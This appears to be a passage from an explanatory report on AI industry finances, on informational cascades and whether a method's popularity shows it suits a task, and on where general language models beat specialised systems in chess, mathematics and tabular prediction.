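OpenAI is also finding it harder to raise money. In early December it was still trying to complete a scaled-back $20 billion funding round. It has committed to spending $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Spread over about four years, that is around $180 billion a year, five times its expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027, which still would not cover a year of that spending.

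The gap may be just as wide across the industry. Francis cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that AI would need to earn $6 trillion a year by 2031 to sustain data-centre construction, and that current uses could bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion. The remaining $4.2 trillion or more would have to come from products that barely exist.

Customers are buying a great deal of AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, Microsoft's grew by 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Executives have an interest in sounding confident, but Anthropic's filing supports them from the buyer's side. The company is paying extra to get computing at short notice, which would probably be cheap if data centres had plenty of unused capacity.

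Many of the commitments run until at least 2030, and shortages in 2026 cannot show how much computing customers will want then. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, roughly a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. About half the total is due before the end of 2030, according to Francis, which works out at around $105 billion a year. Anthropic could not pay that from sales unless its revenue grew by more than half. If revenue grew by 10% a quarter, far below the recent 47%, it would reach that level in a little over a year.

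Demand is real, but investors may have paid too much to meet it. OpenAI's plans seem especially fragile because they depend on several more years of very fast growth, and its losses already exceed its revenue. Anthropic could withstand disappointing results better, but its shareholders might not, because its stock-market value of about $1.4 trillion in early December was more than 20 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

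### Money for other approaches

Two new companies founded by well-known critics of relying on language models have also raised large sums. AMI Labs, started by Yann LeCun, builds "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen in the physical world. A world model might predict that a glass pushed off a table will break, without predicting where every piece will land. A robot could use such predictions to plan its actions. Ineffable Intelligence, started by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, aims to build programs that learn mainly from their own trial and error instead of from human text.

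Each raised about $1 billion in the first half of 2026, before it had a product to sell. By comparison, Google paid a reported £400 million for all of DeepMind in 2014. Investors were therefore paying attention to these alternatives too. According to Fortune, Isomorphic raised another $2.1 billion in 2026, partly to buy more computing power.

The three companies' rounds total a little over $4 billion, about 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of the year. OpenAI is expected to use up $1 billion in cash about every eight days in 2026.

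AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence both use deep learning and hope to build systems with many uses, so investors can back them for the same reason they back language models, which is that the cost of development can be spread across those uses. Only Isomorphic focuses mainly on one field. Funding rounds also don't include research on other approaches inside the large companies. Hassabis told Abram that models like Gemini still need AlphaZero's ability to search and plan, and Google can pay for that work from the same budget as its chatbot.

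## Is a method's popularity evidence that it suits a task?

Investors, companies and more than a billion users have chosen language models. Their choices are good evidence that the models suit a task only if these people would probably have chosen something else had the models done it badly. This is often true of people who test a model on their own work, but much less true of people who follow others.

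A method suits a task if it performs the task well by stated criteria, such as accuracy, cost, reliability and ease of checking. It can meet one criterion and fail another.

### How far popularity should change someone's mind

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of becoming popular if suitable / chance of becoming popular if unsuitable

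Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a hospital wants software to summarise patients' notes, and its managers think a certain language model has an even chance of being suitable. They then learn that most other hospitals use it. The table gives invented figures for three ways those hospitals might have chosen.

| How other hospitals chose | Chance of popularity if suitable | Chance if unsuitable | Likelihood ratio | New probability that it is suitable |
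|---|---|---|---|---|
| They tested it on their own notes | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Most copied a few well-known hospitals | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
| It came free with software they already had | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

The model is equally popular in all three cases, but only in the first should the managers become much more confident.

The ratio also depends on the task. ChatGPT would have reached a billion users whether or not it could predict the shape of a protein, so for that task the ratio is close to 1 and ChatGPT's popularity is almost no evidence either way.

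Popularity has misled people about AI before. Around 1980, companies began to invest heavily in expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-entered facts and if-then rules. These worked for narrow jobs, such as deciding which loans a bank customer qualified for. But Koch and Peterson describe a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system, because nobody had entered the connection between the disease and the patient's sex. The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s.

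In the early 2000s most researchers made the opposite error and undervalued neural networks. Two cases picked with hindsight aren't enough to estimate how often popularity misleads, but both errors lasted for years.

### Independent judges and followers

Suppose several people judge whether a method suits a task, and each is right 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right more often than any one of them. With three judges, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 judges, it is right about 98% of the time, because most errors cancel out.

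Copied judgments don't add up in this way. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each person gets a private hint about its value and sees what everyone earlier did, but not why. Suppose hints are right 60% of the time and the method is suitable.

The first person follows the hint, and the second can work out from that choice what the hint was. If the second person's own hint agrees, the choice is easy. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel, and the second person tosses a coin. There are three possible outcomes:

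- Both adopt: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48
- Both reject: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28
- They choose differently: 1 − 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.24

Suppose the first two people both adopted the method, but the third person's hint is negative. The probability of two adoptions is 0.48 if the method is suitable and, by the same calculation, 0.28 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.71. The negative hint has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.14, which is above 1, so the third person adopts the method despite the hint.

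The fourth person learns nothing from this, because the third would have adopted whatever the hint. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also adopts, and so does everyone after that. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel and the third person starts afresh. This continues until a pair agrees, so the probability that a cascade is right is

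0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28) = 0.63

A million adopters in a cascade provide a likelihood ratio of 1.71, which is the same as the first two alone and barely better than one person's hint. A majority of 101 independent judges provides a ratio of nearly 50. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is less than 0.1%.

Public test results make a cascade much more likely to be right. If hints are right 75% of the time, a cascade is right 81% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that this rises to 86% if, on average, one extra hint becomes public for every thousand people, and to 98% if ten do.

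Because people who copy others add no information, even weak contrary evidence can end a cascade. This may have happened among 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. A new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse. The new seed would still have looked better in a trial that measured only yield.

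The model is deliberately simple, and in practice people can often see the results of others' choices as well as the choices themselves. If everyone could also see all the earlier hints, a long enough run of contrary hints would change what people did. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues review three decades of later work in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and find that learning from others can either combine what many people know or stop further learning completely.

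### When popularity makes a method better

People may also have a good reason to choose a popular method, because it has more software, more trained staff and more people finding its faults. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur modelled competition between technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them.

Suppose half of all buyers value method A at 10 points and method B at 7, while the other half value A at 7 and B at 10. Each earlier buyer adds one point to the method they chose. Buyers arrive in random order and at first choose by taste. But once A has four more buyers than B, its four extra points make it the better choice even for buyers who prefer B (7 + 4 = 11, against 10). From then on, everyone picks A. If a few more of B's supporters had arrived early, B would have won instead.

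Economists call this lock-in. A buyer who picks A is right to do so, because A is more useful by then, whereas a follower in a cascade may be making a mistake. But A's popularity is not evidence that A was the better method to develop. B might have gained two points for each buyer who adopted it, but no single buyer would have had a reason to go first.

Lock-in is also harder to undo than a cascade. A small piece of news can break a cascade, whereas shared benefits hold people more firmly as more of them join. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) mentions nuclear power as an example. Early military demand favoured a reactor design less suited to civilian use, and the industry stayed with it.

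Transformers have similar advantages, besides the hardware lottery that helped them at the start. Engineers know how to train them, and a lot of software supports them. A company that picks a transformer today may be choosing well for these reasons, even if some neglected architecture would have been better if it had received as much work.

### Contests that unpopular methods could win

AI research has not been a pure cascade, largely because researchers hold public contests. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and counted keywords in 90,000 papers from 14 conferences to trace how these contests shaped the field. The contests began at DARPA, the American military's research agency, after disappointment with earlier AI had led to funding cuts. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed a speech recognition contest. Each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not processed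 before, the team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering". The statistical method won narrowly, and a year later, when five more teams competed, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

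A result like this is much more likely if the method suits the task than if it doesn't, because a program that transcribed badly would have lost. Popularity can't explain the win, since the method was unpopular. The same applies to AlexNet's win in the 2012 image contest, where it was the only deep-learning entry.

Later victories are weaker evidence. By 2014 almost every team in the image contest used convolutional networks, so another win for these networks was little evidence about methods that nobody had entered. Koch and Peterson argue that the contests also made researchers cautious, because when a paper needs a record score to be published, the safest career choice is to improve the current winning method slightly. A senior scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing was "the path of least resistance".

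The contests mostly measured only accuracy. In the early years of machine learning, papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of top scores have largely replaced those graphs. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows one very productive crop. They argue that the field gained accuracy but lost simplicity, ease of explanation, and efficient use of data and electricity. Those qualities may matter to a hospital that has few records or must justify each decision to a patient.

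How well a method suits a task depends on the criterion, as AlphaFold shows. It did superbly in a contest for predicting protein structures, but Koch and Peterson point out that biologists are no closer to understanding how a protein folds. AlphaFold is therefore more useful to a drug designer who needs a protein's shape than to a biophysicist who wants to explain the folding.

Contests can also show a popular method's limits. In 2017, social scientists ran one to predict how children's lives would turn out, using data from a long-running study of American families. The machine-learning models of the time could not predict the outcomes well from such sparse data.

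The evidence for a monoculture also has limits. Researchers who worked on other methods may have published outside the 14 conferences. The paper counts end in 2018 and the history in 2021, so neither covers what happened after ChatGPT's release.

### What language researchers did

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers in language processing for a 2025 oral history of those years. Their accounts describe researchers both copying methods and testing them.

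Anna Rogers remembered that when she was a junior researcher, her group decided to work on BERT "because that's what's trending". She went along because she felt in no position to say the field was wrong. Her decision resembled that of the third person in a cascade.

Christopher Potts of Stanford gave GPT-3 some logic questions to show his colleagues that it was only a party trick, but after several attempts he had to admit that it was much more. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the subjects of his recent students' doctorates and concluded that he could use it to reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month.

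These two tests are stronger evidence that a method suits a task than most adoptions are, because Potts expected the model to fail and both men knew the tasks well enough to recognise a failure. Other specialists had also started out sceptical, including a team that looked at transformers in 2017 and decided they were a passing fad.

After ChatGPT came out, whole lines of research ended. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that the problems many researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference the following week, people asked each other what was left to work on. A year later, according to the doctoral student Liam Dugan, the same conference was full of work on prompting and evaluating language models.

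Some people switched to language models without judging the models for themselves. Nazneen Rajani, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said the company dismissed some of its research team and assigned the rest either to build language models or to train them to follow instructions. People who switch on a manager's orders add to a method's popularity, but their decisions are not independent evidence that the method suits a task.

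The popularity of large language models may also have made researchers less receptive to criticism of them. In late 2023 Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, reported that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. Colleagues who had run no experiments of their own questioned hers, and she said it was almost as if she had hurt their baby. The models of 2026 do far harder mathematics, but a field that reacts this way to contrary results will be slower to find other weaknesses.

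Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India described a task for which models' success in English was poor evidence that they would suit Hindi readers. After ChatGPT appeared, the first plan in India was to let models work in English and translate the results. But a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie, even in Hindi, still puzzles a reader who has never heard of key lime pie.

A magazine chose these 19 people, and they were recalling events from years earlier, so their accounts can't show how common each motive was. The accounts do suggest that some experts tested the models early and changed their minds, and that many others then followed for a mixture of reasons, including jobs and fashion.

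### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues looked for narrowing in AI research using 1.84 million papers posted to a large online archive by August 2020. They identified the AI papers, used a statistical model to sort their contents into 557 topics, and measured the diversity of those topics in three ways.

The simplest measure is how evenly papers are spread over topics. If four topics each have a quarter of the papers, two papers picked at random share a topic 25% of the time. If one topic has 70% and the others have 10% each, the figure is 52%. A second measure also accounts for how closely related the topics are. The third depends only on how different the topics are, not on how many papers each one has.

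On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off from about 2017. The third measure followed a different course, growing earlier. Repeating the analysis with other definitions of AI and another topic model gave broadly similar results, though diversity declined in some versions. Topics therefore became more varied in the early years of the deep-learning boom.

Koch and Peterson counted methods, while Klinger and colleagues counted topics, so their findings don't contradict each other. Researchers who apply one method to medicine, translation and robotics make the field more varied by topic and less varied by method.

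In random samples of 1,000 papers, Klinger and colleagues also found that research involving companies covered a narrower range than other research on every measure. The gap is less certain when they compare 188 organisations and allow for how much each one publishes. Only five of their 18 estimates are more than twice their margin of uncertainty, though all five point the same way. Stanford and MIT were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so the difference is not simply between companies and universities.

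Two newer studies cover the years after ChatGPT's release. In one, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading AI conferences.

| Year | All papers | Papers with a language-model keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Fewer than 340 | Under 4% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% |

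Language models became the largest single topic, but four-fifths of the papers in 2025 had no language-model keyword, and the number of those papers had nearly doubled since 2022. Some of them must have used language models anyway, so the real share of papers using language models is more than one-fifth. Work on diffusion models grew even faster, from about 128 papers to 2,101. Older topics did less well. For example, the number of papers on neural machine translation at the main language conference peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022.

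Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether early growth in a topic's papers predicts a later surge. Of the topics their method picked out, 27% went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of all topics. So early popularity among researchers is fairly weak evidence even of later popularity.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much vocabulary differed between random pairs of papers from the same year, for each year from 2015 to 2025. The average difference barely changed in mathematics and physics, but in computer science, where they had about 440,000 papers, it fell in almost a straight line. The fall began long before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

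Computer science is becoming more uniform, but language models did not start the trend or visibly speed it up. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to the field's convergence on subjects such as deep learning and generative AI. Computer science could become more uniform in this way even if AI papers stayed as varied as ever. If AI grew from a third of all computer science papers to two-thirds, the chance that two randomly chosen papers were both about AI would rise from 11% to 44%.

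Standard formats may also account for some of the fall. In biology and medicine, most of an apparent decline vanished when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases, such as licensing terms. They did not make this correction for computer science, where papers have also become more alike in structure.

The claim of a monoculture is about the overall variety of methods in AI since 2022, which none of these studies measures. The best-supported conclusion is that language models have taken a large and fast-growing share of a field that was already converging.

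### The argument for specialised systems

Some researchers believe this concentration is a mistake. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should stop aiming for general intelligence and instead judge systems by how quickly they learn useful new tasks. Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, has long experience and also a commercial interest in the argument, because his company AMI Labs is developing an alternative to language models.

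Their central claim is that a system with limited resources does better at one task if it doesn't have to use any of them on others. They argue, for example, that different AI systems should fold proteins and fold laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold. They also cite experiments in which tasks sometimes interfered with one another when one network was trained on several.

Goldfeder and colleagues support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is correct but has little bearing on real tasks. Suppose a program sees the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess the next one. If every possible sequence is equally likely, 0 and 1 follow equally often, and no rule does better than chance. In the real world, patterns tend to continue, so one method can do well on a huge range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that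 training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, as translation and summarising do.

They also argue for specialisation by noting that some large models send each input to a specialised part of the network. This supports specialisation as an engineering choice, but it doesn't favour separate products, because a customer still buys a single model and types every request into the same box.

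Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens on the way to a correct answer, although a common argument implies that answers of that length should almost always be wrong. The argument is that if a model has a chance e of making a fatal error at each token, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, that probability is less than 0.01% for 10,000 tokens. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, and models trained on problems with checkable answers learn to go back and fix mistakes.

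Their case for diversity is stronger. They write that "homogeneity kills research", because a field that tries fewer ideas is more likely to get stuck with a mediocre one. The usual reply is that concentration speeds progress, and Goldfeder and colleagues concede that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum. Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarks with much of the field's speed. Researchers can compare results immediately, and an improvement to a shared architecture helps everyone who uses it. Computer-vision researchers, for example, have adopted methods from language models. Their main conference had no papers on large language models before 2020, and these models are now among its ten most common topics.

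Both sides can be right, because concentrating on one approach can leave better ones undiscovered. Suppose a field has 100 teams, and each team that works on an alternative has a 1% chance of finding something better. The chance that at least one team succeeds is about 10% if 10 teams work on alternatives and about 40% if 50 do. Moving the additional 40 teams to alternatives would therefore make a discovery more likely, but it would slow the main approach, perhaps by a lot.

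Individual researchers are unlikely to strike the best balance between popular methods and alternatives. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which researchers have strong reasons to work on the leading technology even when society would benefit from keeping an alternative alive. A researcher who preserves an alternative bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. Deep learning itself depended on a few people who kept working on neural networks when the approach was out of fashion. That is a good reason to fund some unpopular methods, but it doesn't show which ones will succeed.

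### What users' choices show

Ordinary users have less reason than researchers to follow a field's fashions. When they can tell a good answer from a bad one, their continued use of ChatGPT is much closer to independent judgment than to copying other people's choices.

Economists measure the value of such use as consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $30 for a book and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $10. For a free product, the surplus is the product's whole value, which researchers can estimate by asking people how much money they would want to give it up for a month.

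Stanford HAI's 2026 report puts the surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year in the United States. Spread over the roughly 150 million American adults who use it, that is about $1,150 each, or $95 a month. A few heavy users could account for much of the total. Even so, few people would value a tool that highly if it regularly failed at what they used it for.

The estimate covers only the uses people chose. Suppose someone tries a chatbot on ten tasks, finds that it does four of them well, and values those four at $1,000 a year. The whole $1,000 counts towards the surplus. The six failures don't reduce it, because the person stops using the chatbot for those tasks. Tasks that nobody has tried aren't included either.

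The estimate also cannot reflect mistakes that users fail to notice. It is therefore good evidence that a method suits tasks such as rewording an email, where the user can judge the result, but poor evidence that the method suits giving medical or legal advice.

A small consumer surplus would not prove that a method was unsuitable, either. AlphaFold is accurate, but few consumers would ask for any money to give it up.

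## Where do general-purpose models beat specialised systems, and where do they not?

By late 2026, language models had overtaken specialised AI systems in mathematics. Specialised systems were still stronger at chess and usually at making predictions from tables of data, and the leading weather models were specialised too. Some products use a language model to handle the request and a specialised program to do the calculation.

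### Chess: language models against engines

The best-known chess tournaments for language models exclude dedicated chess programs. According to Chessdom, OpenAI's o3 won an August 2025 exhibition on Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the platform's chess ranking (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

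In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour. On every turn a model receives the position and all earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves and no tools. A model that fails four times in a row to give a legal move loses the game. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325, GPT-5.2 was rated 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236. These ratings are not comparable with human ones, because the organisers set the weakest model's rating to zero.

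Chess engines don't make illegal moves, because they choose from a list of legal moves that their own code generates. A language model that gives an illegal move 2% of the time has a 55% chance of giving at least one over 40 moves (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). *ChessArena* (2025) found that o3 gave illegal moves 1.6% of the time in one style of play and 2.1% in another. In the first style, 51% of o3's replies were in the wrong format, which is more a failure to follow the test's instructions than a failure at chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that errors cluster late in the game, especially for weaker models, even though every prompt includes the current position.

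Comparing language models with chess engines requires ratings on the same scale. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen rated two leading language models in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) while testing Queen, their combination of a small language model and a network from the engine Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports the ratings they gave Queen's two parts.

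| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster, in fast online games | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen's language model alone | 514 |

A rating difference predicts the share of points a player will score, counting a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

The chess engine Leela's neural network has only 240 million parameters, but it is rated 786 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and should score about 99% in games against that model. The full engine also uses search and is stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3444 for Leela and 3652 for Stockfish, though on a different scale.

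Small differences between published ratings mean little. *CHSM8* (2026), a separate study, rated Queen at 2354 after 200 games, 343 points below its developers' figure. But that discrepancy is less than half the rating gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Leela's network.

Language models are improving quickly. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models beat an engine built to play like a human amateur, and some lost to a program that picked moves at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays far better than those models, and newer models may be better still. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 147,015 matches to rank 39 language models on ten games, including chess. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, 197 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

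This combined ranking is a poor guide to chess alone. Gemini 3 Flash was 364 points ahead of GPT-5.2 at chess in February, but is less than one point ahead in the combined ranking. The newest models could therefore have gained much more than 197 points at chess, but they would need to gain nearly 800 to match Leela's network without search.

Language models also cost more to run. Gemini 4 Carbon cost an average of about 28 cents a turn over the ten games, so a 40-move game would cost about $11, while Stockfish is free and runs on an ordinary laptop.

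A chess engine can use the same architecture as a language model and keep its advantage. Leela now uses a transformer, and *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the change added more than 100 points to Leela's rating and that versions with a transformer have beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments. Leela's transformer was trained only on chess. Engine developers also put a great deal of work into this one game. The Stockfish project, for example, tests more than 10,000 possible improvements a year.

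### Mathematics: from special-purpose provers to general models

In mathematics, general-purpose models caught up with specialised systems within a year. DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, which paired a language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

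People also translated the problems into formal language for the systems. AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them, while the pupils had two sessions of four and a half hours.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of Gemini called Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It worked from the original wording, wrote ordinary proofs for human graders and kept to the time limit. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score. Neither used a proof checker during the contest, but Google had given Gemini extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. Deep Think also searched by exploring several approaches in parallel, unlike AlphaZero, which searches move by move.

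The 2024 and 2025 results are for different problems, so the seven-point difference is not a precise measure of progress. More importantly, a general model no longer needed people to translate the questions or a program to check each step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field.

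Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he began with a simpler case and steered the work towards one in which he might combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The result therefore shows what an expert and a general model can achieve together, but not whether either would have found the proof alone.

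Specialised programs checked the proof, which was too long for any person to check line by line. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls checking the proof in Lean a much stricter test than asking another language model whether it looks convincing. Experts still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. The two main organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library have since endorsed the proof.

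The proof establishes with certainty that the hypothesis is true, but it does not yet help mathematicians understand why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Results like this can also be expensive. In September, OpenAI released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on it, according to a headline in the newsletter that published Williams's article.

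Techniques developed by human experts still matter for some problems. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Its rank is the number of independent solutions, in whole numbers or fractions, needed to generate infinitely many others. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But these searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and Quanta Magazine presented them that November as an example of AI's current limits.

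### Tables of data: the old methods and a new rival

Banks, hospitals and shops keep much of their information in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each measurement. A typical task is to predict one column from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Boosted decision trees were for many years the usual choice for such predictions.

A decision tree sorts cases using simple questions about them. *TLRD* (2026), a paper on language models and tables, explains that boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients will stay, and has records of four patients. The program first predicts their average stay, six days, for everyone.

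| Patient | Actual stay | Starting prediction | After tree 1 (age) | After tree 2 (type of admission) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, planned | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Under 65, emergency | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 or over, planned | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 65 or over, emergency | 12 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

On average, the younger patients stayed three days less than predicted, and the older ones three days more. The first tree therefore separates them by age, and the program adjusts each prediction by only half the average error, or 1.5 days, so that no single tree has too much influence. The second tree separates planned from emergency admissions and reduces the remaining errors. The average error falls from 3 days to 2.25 after the first tree and 1.75 after the second. Real programs use hundreds or thousands of trees.

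TabPFN, from the German company Prior Labs, is a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial tables. A user gives it a table with known answers and some new rows, and it predicts the missing answers without further training. Like GPT-3, it learns a task from examples in its input, but it processes tables instead of text.

TabArena, a widely used benchmark, compares methods on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 to represent real data, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). The table below gives results from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). "Tuned" means the program tried many settings for each dataset, and "combined" means it averaged several of the resulting models.

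| Method | Type | Rating | Training time (seconds per 1,000 rows) | Prediction time (seconds per 1,000 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Transformer for tables | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Neural network trained on each table | 1474 | 2,951 | 12 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1404 | 417 | 2.6 |
| CatBoost, standard settings | Boosted trees | 1355 | 5.9 | 0.02 |
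| LightGBM, standard settings | Boosted trees | 1178 | 2.0 | 0.14 |

The ratings work like chess ratings, so TabPFN-3.5 should beat tuned LightGBM on about 93% of tests. But they don't measure how large each win is. Prior Labs also reports how much a user of each method would gain by switching to the best method for every dataset, which is 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for tuned LightGBM. That difference is worthwhile but much smaller than the win rate suggests.

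CatBoost with its default settings is a good baseline that needs little compute. It comes within 50 points of tuned LightGBM after a few seconds of training, and it makes predictions about 20 times as fast as TabPFN-3.5.

Prior Labs has an obvious interest in these results, and *Beyond IID* (2026) discloses ties between the company and the people who maintain TabArena. Most TabArena tests use randomly chosen rows, which closely resemble the training rows. A harder benchmark tests predictions for later dates, or for a hospital or country missing from the training data. Prior Labs reports that ordinary neural networks, when tuned and combined, still do best on this benchmark and on very large tables. When it left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched those networks on later dates and new groups. *Beyond IID* also cites a 2026 medical study that, according to its title,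 found that established methods match table models in clinical predictions.

### Language models on the same tables

Language models do much worse when they have to make such predictions directly. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the training and test rows in a single message, with no tools. They scored its accuracy on a scale where 0 meant always guessing the most common answer and 1 meant matching the best of eight standard methods. Claude averaged 0.42 across 11 datasets.

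They then looked for the cause and found that Claude's predictions got worse as it had to combine more columns. With two columns, its predictions resembled those of a method that looks for the most similar known cases. With 16 or more, it usually did no better than guessing the most common answer. The standard methods stayed level or improved as columns were added. Claude could read the table, since it could find and copy a column that contained the answer, even among 60 others. Rounding the numbers did not help, and neither did asking for fewer predictions at a time.

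The researchers also found that Claude had memorised some well-known datasets. When they removed every training row with a particular answer, all eight standard methods scored zero on that answer because they relied only on the supplied rows. Claude still got it right almost every time for two of the datasets, one on breast cancer and one on iris flowers. A good score on a public dataset is therefore weak evidence that a language model will do well on a company's private records.

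A language model can still be useful when there are few past cases to learn from. Ding (2026), in *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model*, estimated how many are needed before a trained model becomes the better choice. Ding's formula for a trained model's error is:

error = a / N^b + c

The trained model's error is a/N^b + c, where N is the number of past cases with known answers, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each dataset. A language model that isn't trained on those cases has a fixed error. If that error is 0.2, and a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the trained model matches it at N = 100, because 1/√100 + 0.1 = 0.2, and does better with more cases.

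The experiment used 18 tables on subjects such as loans, house prices and heart disease. Each of 126 students tested two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, on three of the tables with several kinds of prompt. Ding compared the best prompt for each table with several trained methods. With the available data, the trained method won 86% of comparisons, and 94% when it was boosted trees or random forests, a related method. Where the trained method overtook the prompt within the range of the data, it typically did so at about 6% of the training rows, or 300 rows out of 5,000.

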